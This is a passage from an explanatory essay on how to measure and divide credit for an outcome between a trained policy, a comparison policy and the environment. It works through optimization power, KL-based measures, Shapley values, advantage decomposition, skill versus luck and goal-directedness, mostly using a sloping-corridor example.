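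One reply used the tidying robot to show that this doesn't follow. Suppose the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits, however well the observer understands the robot. Learning more about the room can raise or lower the score. For example, an observer who becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy should give the robot more bits. For anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds, a later reply suggested running a controlled experiment by setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and recording what happens.

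Another commenter argued that every measure needs a default, and that a measure without an explicit default will turn out to be equivalent to one that has it. On this view, the best an investigator can do is state the default openly.

These replies address the worry about the observer's knowledge, but not the question of which experiment to run. Staying put, stepping at random and always going left all give valid experiments in the corridor, and they lead to 0, 0.18 and 10.0 bits. The choice must depend on the decision that the number will inform. If a factory would otherwise install a simple fixed schedule, that schedule is the right default, and a comparison with an empty workbench would overstate the trained policy's contribution.

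Yudkowsky noticed that people already do something similar. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because they compare it with what a person could do without effort instead of with random noise. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

### What a well-behaved measure looks like

Optimization power uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that takes this into account. They assume a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how desirable it is, and compare the average utility under the policy with the average under the default. They list six conditions:

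- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
- A policy that leaves average utility at its default level scores zero.
- A policy with higher average utility gets a higher score.
- The score is an average of scores for individual outcomes, weighted by how often the policy produces them.

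They proved that a measure meets all six only if it has the form

score = (average utility with the policy − average utility by default) / scale,

where the scale is positive and may depend on the default and the utilities, but not on the policy.

The proof starts from the last condition, which gives every outcome its own score. The fifth condition ensures that these scores rank every possible mixture of outcomes in the same order as the utilities do. A standard theorem in decision theory shows that two sets of numbers can rank all mixtures the same way only if they differ in nothing but their units and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The fourth condition fixes the zero point, leaving only the units open.

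MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this result disappointing, because they had hoped for a measure as informative as Shannon's information and got little more than rescaled utility. They treat it as moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure under these conditions, though a clever choice of scale might still turn out to be interesting.

The result is more encouraging for someone evaluating a policy. If the target has a utility of 1 and the trap 0, and the scale is the difference between them, the score is the difference in success rates. The trained policy's 11.6-percentage-point advantage over random steps therefore satisfies every condition on the list.

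Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. The conditions are open to dispute, though. One commenter asked why robbing someone at gunpoint should count as less optimization than taking a menial job that pays better, when getting away with robbery is harder. A measure that meets MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions gives more credit for getting what one wants, while Yudkowsky's gives more for reaching outcomes that are unlikely by default.

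### The smallest change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested giving up the last condition. *Optimisation Measures* describes the idea as finding the least disturbance to the default that would produce a result at least as good as the policy's. The disturbance is measured by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p,

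KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)).

The policy's score is the smallest KL(q‖p), where p is the default and q is any distribution whose average utility is at least as high as the policy's. If the policy does worse than the default, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would raise the policy's results to the default level.

Using the smallest disturbance avoids crediting a policy for changes that don't matter. Suppose a robot picks up each of two equally good cups half the time by default, and training makes it always pick the red one. Its behavior is now 1 bit away from the default, but the default already does as well, so the smallest disturbance needed is zero and the policy's score is zero.

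The next table applies three measures to policies in the sloping corridor, with random steps to the left or right as the default.

| Policy | Difference in success | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (trained) | +11.6 points | 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Random: left, right or stay | +5.9 points | 0.17 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Random: left or right | 0 | 0.16 bits | 0 |
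| Always left | −88.3 points | 0.00 bits | −8.3 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the random policy 0.16 bits of credit when compared with itself. This is the average of 0.18 bits for each of the 88.4 percent of runs that reach the target and zero for the rest. The measure is never negative, so it also can't distinguish a useless policy from a harmful one. Garrabrant's measure fixes both problems and agrees with Yudkowsky's when a policy always succeeds.

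A drawback of Garrabrant's measure is that it doesn't score individual runs, so an investigator has to estimate the policy's success rate first and then calculate the bits, instead of averaging scores across runs. The measure is also still infinite if the policy sometimes succeeds and the default never does.

### When policy and slope would each be enough

None of these scales shows how to assign credit when either of two causes could have produced the outcome alone. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*. For example, a walker that stays put on the slope is certain to reach cell 10 eventually, and so is one that always goes right on a flat floor. When both the policy of going right and the slope are present, removing either one doesn't change whether the walker arrives. If each gets credit only for what its removal would change, neither gets any, even though a walker with neither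 would never arrive.

The case is less extreme if the comparison policy steps left or right at random. Testing both policies on both floors gives four success rates.

| Floor | Random policy | Trained policy | Added by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Sloping | 88.4% | 100% | 11.6 points |
| Added by the slope | 38.4 points | 0 points | |

Together, the policy and the slope raise success from 50 to 100 percent. If we add the policy first, it gets all 50 points and the slope gets none. If we add the slope first, it gets 38.4 points and the policy gets the remaining 11.6. The *Shapley value*, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, takes the average over both orders:

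policy's share = (50 + 11.6)/2 = 30.8 points,

slope's share = (38.4 + 0)/2 = 19.2 points.

With more than two parts, the rule averages over every order in which they could be added. Let v(S) be the success rate when only the parts in the group S are present. With n parts altogether, the share of part j is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of parts in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before j.

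Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the Shapley value to divide an effect among several agents. They cite a 1985 theorem by Young that only the Shapley value has four properties. The shares add up to the whole, a part that never makes a difference gets nothing, and parts that contribute equally get equal shares. A part's share also depends only on the differences it makes itself, and never falls when those differences grow.

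These properties are reasonable, but they don't determine which parts to count or what to replace those parts with. Dividing credit between the policy and the slope requires a comparison environment as well as a comparison policy, and a flat floor is only one option. If the comparison floor slopes equally steeply toward the trap, random steps succeed there in 11.6 percent of runs and the trained policy in 99.9 percent. The policy's share rises to 50.0 points and the slope's to 38.4, although the real corridor hasn't changed.

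Credit also depends on how the parts are listed. In the overdetermined case, with staying put as the comparison and a flat floor as the alternative, the policy and the slope get 50 points each. Suppose two contractors each built half of the slope, and either half would eventually carry a motionless walker to the target. Counting the halves separately gives three parts, each sufficient alone, so each gets 33.3 points. The policy loses a third of its credit because the slope now counts as two parts.

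Parts can also be complements, which help only in combination. The bacteria that swam through funnels are close to a pure case, because the funnels had no effect on bacteria that couldn't swim, and swimming produced no imbalance without funnels. Averaging over the two orders gives swimming and funnels half of the effect each. A policy and a slope that would each suffice get the same equal split, so the split doesn't show whether removing one part would destroy the effect, as it does with complements, or leave it unchanged.

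A simple calculation distinguishes the two situations:

interaction = v(both) − v(policy only) − v(environment only) + v(neither).

The interaction term is positive when the parts complement each other and negative when they can substitute for each other. In the table of four success rates, it is 100 − 100 − 88.4 + 50, or −38.4 points. Anyone who publishes Shapley shares should therefore publish the success rates behind them. Someone deciding whether to keep the policy in the real corridor also needs to know that it adds 11.6 points there, because its Shapley share of 30.8 points gives half the weight to its contribution on a flat floor, which this walker will never cross.

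### Which steps earned the credit

An investigator may also want to know when during a run the policy made its contribution. The *performance difference lemma* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) divides the gap between two policies among individual actions. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives it from a more general formula.

Let V₀(s) be the probability of success from state s under the comparison policy, and Q₀(s,a) the Q-value of action a under the same policy, as defined earlier. The difference between them is the action's *advantage*,

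A₀(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) − V₀(s).

The lemma states that

trained policy's success − comparison policy's success = average of Σ A₀(sₜ,aₜ),

where the sum covers every step t of a run and the average is over runs of the trained policy.

We can assign credit by moving the handover from the trained policy to the comparison policy one step later at a time. If the comparison policy controls the walker from the start, the success rate is 88.4 percent. If the trained policy takes the first step and then hands over, the rate is 92.8 percent, so we credit that step with the difference of 4.4 percentage points. Each later handover raises the rate a little more, until the trained policy controls the whole run.

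| Cell | Success if random steps take over here | Success if they take over after one step right | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.4% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| 6 | 92.8% | 95.8% | 3.0 points |
| 7 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 2.0 points |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 1.3 points |
| 9 | 99.1% | 100% | 0.9 points |

The credits add up to 11.6 points, apart from rounding. The first step gets five times as much credit as the last, even though the action is the same, because a random walker is more likely to reach the trap from cell 5 than from cell 9.

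The lemma also works with the two policies exchanged, but it then assigns the credit differently. We now follow runs of the random policy and measure how much each step loses if the trained policy takes over afterward. The trained policy succeeds from every inner cell, so a random step loses nothing unless it takes the walker into the trap. That can happen only when the walker chooses left in cell 1. All 11.6 points therefore go to cell 1, which the trained policy never visits.

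Both calculations are correct. The first shows how the trained policy's actual steps protect a walker that might later switch to random steps, and the second shows which mistake makes random steps fail. A chart of credit over time needs a label identifying which calculation it shows.

### Skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf's more general formula applies to a single run instead of an average. They start with two people who buy lottery tickets with their favorite numbers, and one wins. The winner's choice led to the prize, but it was no better than the loser's because every ticket had the same chance.

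To separate the two influences, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, their formula is

result of the run = V(start) + Σ A(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁).

V is the average result under some policy. A, called *skill*, is the advantage of each action under that policy. B, called *luck*, is how much better the next state is than the average next state after that action. Luck averages to zero over many runs, which leaves the performance difference lemma.

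Suppose a walker in the sloping corridor follows the random policy and chooses left in cell 5, but the slope pushes it right. Choosing left lowers the chance of success from 88.4 to 83.9 percent, which is −4.5 points of skill. The push then raises the chance to 92.8 percent, which is 8.9 points of luck.

The formula gives no skill to a deterministic policy that is evaluated with its own values. The advantages of all the actions in a state, weighted by how often the policy chooses them, average to zero. A deterministic policy chooses only one action in each state, so that action's advantage is zero. For the corridor's trained policy, V(start) is 100 percent, and skill and luck are both zero. To credit the policy with anything, the investigator has to use the comparison policy's values instead. The same run then divides into 88.4 points of baseline, 11.6 of skill and none of luck.

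Luck is also different from the environment's share. The slope's steady help is part of the 88.4-point baseline, while luck includes only departures from what the environment does on average.

Pan and Schölkopf developed the formula to improve learning and tested it on simplified Atari games. Including luck produced better policies in games with randomness and made no difference in the others. To estimate luck, the method has to learn how the environment behaves, which takes more computation.

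### Tracing the effect of one action

An early action can affect the outcome by changing the state directly and by changing what everyone does later. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two effects for a single action in a run that has already happened.

In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. The treatment fails. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that it would have succeeded with a probability of 82 percent if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. To explain this effect, they compare three versions of the run:

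1. The run as it happened, which failed.
2. A run with the original treatment at step 10, but with all later treatments as they would have been after the override. It succeeds with a probability of about 37.4 percent.
3. A run in which the override happens and everything follows from it. It succeeds with a probability of 82 percent.

The change from the first version to the second is the effect that passes through later decisions, which is 45.6 percent of the total. The change from the second to the third is the effect that passes through the patient's condition, which is the other 54.4 percent. A Shapley division of the first part attributes 26.5 percent of the total effect to the AI's later decisions and 19.1 percent to the clinician's.

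This method changes the decisions first and the patient's condition second. The opposite order could split the credit differently. It would hold the later treatments fixed and let the patient's condition change, like the frozen response used earlier to test what a policy corrects. In another simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues show that measuring each route separately, starting from the original run each time, gives two effects that don't add up to the total. They also measured the AI's and the clinician's effects separately, and across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the two differed from their combined effect by up to 95 percent.

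The split can also miss the contribution of a policy that helps without reacting. If someone forces the corridor's walker to the left once, the trained policy still chooses "right" at every later step. Its decisions are the same in all three versions, so the forced step has its whole effect through the walker's position.

Claims about what would have happened in a particular run need stronger assumptions than success rates do. The slope in the corridor pushes the walker in a fifth of all steps, but that frequency doesn't determine whether the slope would have pushed at the same moments if the walker had acted differently. Several causal models can fit the same recorded data and give different answers to such questions. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among them by assuming that the sources of randomness are independent and affect outcomes in a regular order, and they acknowledge that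 such assumptions often fail in practice. In a simulator, the investigator can fix the random events in advance, but the answer still depends on how the programmer wrote them.

### Whether the policy was aiming

MacDermott and other colleagues later proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines it as how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. It doesn't measure credit, though it can look as if it does. To calculate it, we take the most random policy at each level of competence at the goal and use the one that best predicts the system's behavior.

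For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Its score is 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behavior is equally predictable from the goal. A measure of credit for getting cheese would give these two mice scores with opposite signs.

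The score falls when a goal becomes easier, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the policy is directed toward it. In a small grid world with a cliff, extending the goal from one square to four lowered the score of policies that were optimal for that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the idea with a mouse near a black hole. Whichever way the mouse moves, it ends up in the hole, so we can't distinguish seeking the hole from wandering. If the model gives every route the same utility, the formula assigns every possible behavior a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the result depends on how the modeler represents the mouse's choices, and that such scores measure how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of it. Assigning credit is easy in this case because the mouse's policy makes no difference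 to where it ends up, whatever the mouse was trying to do.

### What a report of credit must state

A reader can interpret an amount of credit only if the report includes the choices behind it:

- **The outcome:** what counts as success, the starting states, the deadline and the boundary between policy and environment.
- **The comparison:** which policy replaced the trained one and why, with both success rates and the number of runs.
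- **The scale:** percentage points, bits or time saved, and for bits, which measure.
- **The division, if there is one:** the list of parts, what replaced each of them, and the success rate for every combination.
- **The timing, if credit is assigned to steps:** whose runs the investigator followed and which policy took over after each step.

For the corridor, such a report could read: "From cell 5 on the slope, with no deadline, the trained policy reaches the target in 100 percent of runs, and stepping left or right at random reaches it in 88.4 percent, so the policy adds 11.6 percentage points over random steps. Compared with staying put, it does not raise the success rate, but it shortens the average run from 25 steps to 5."
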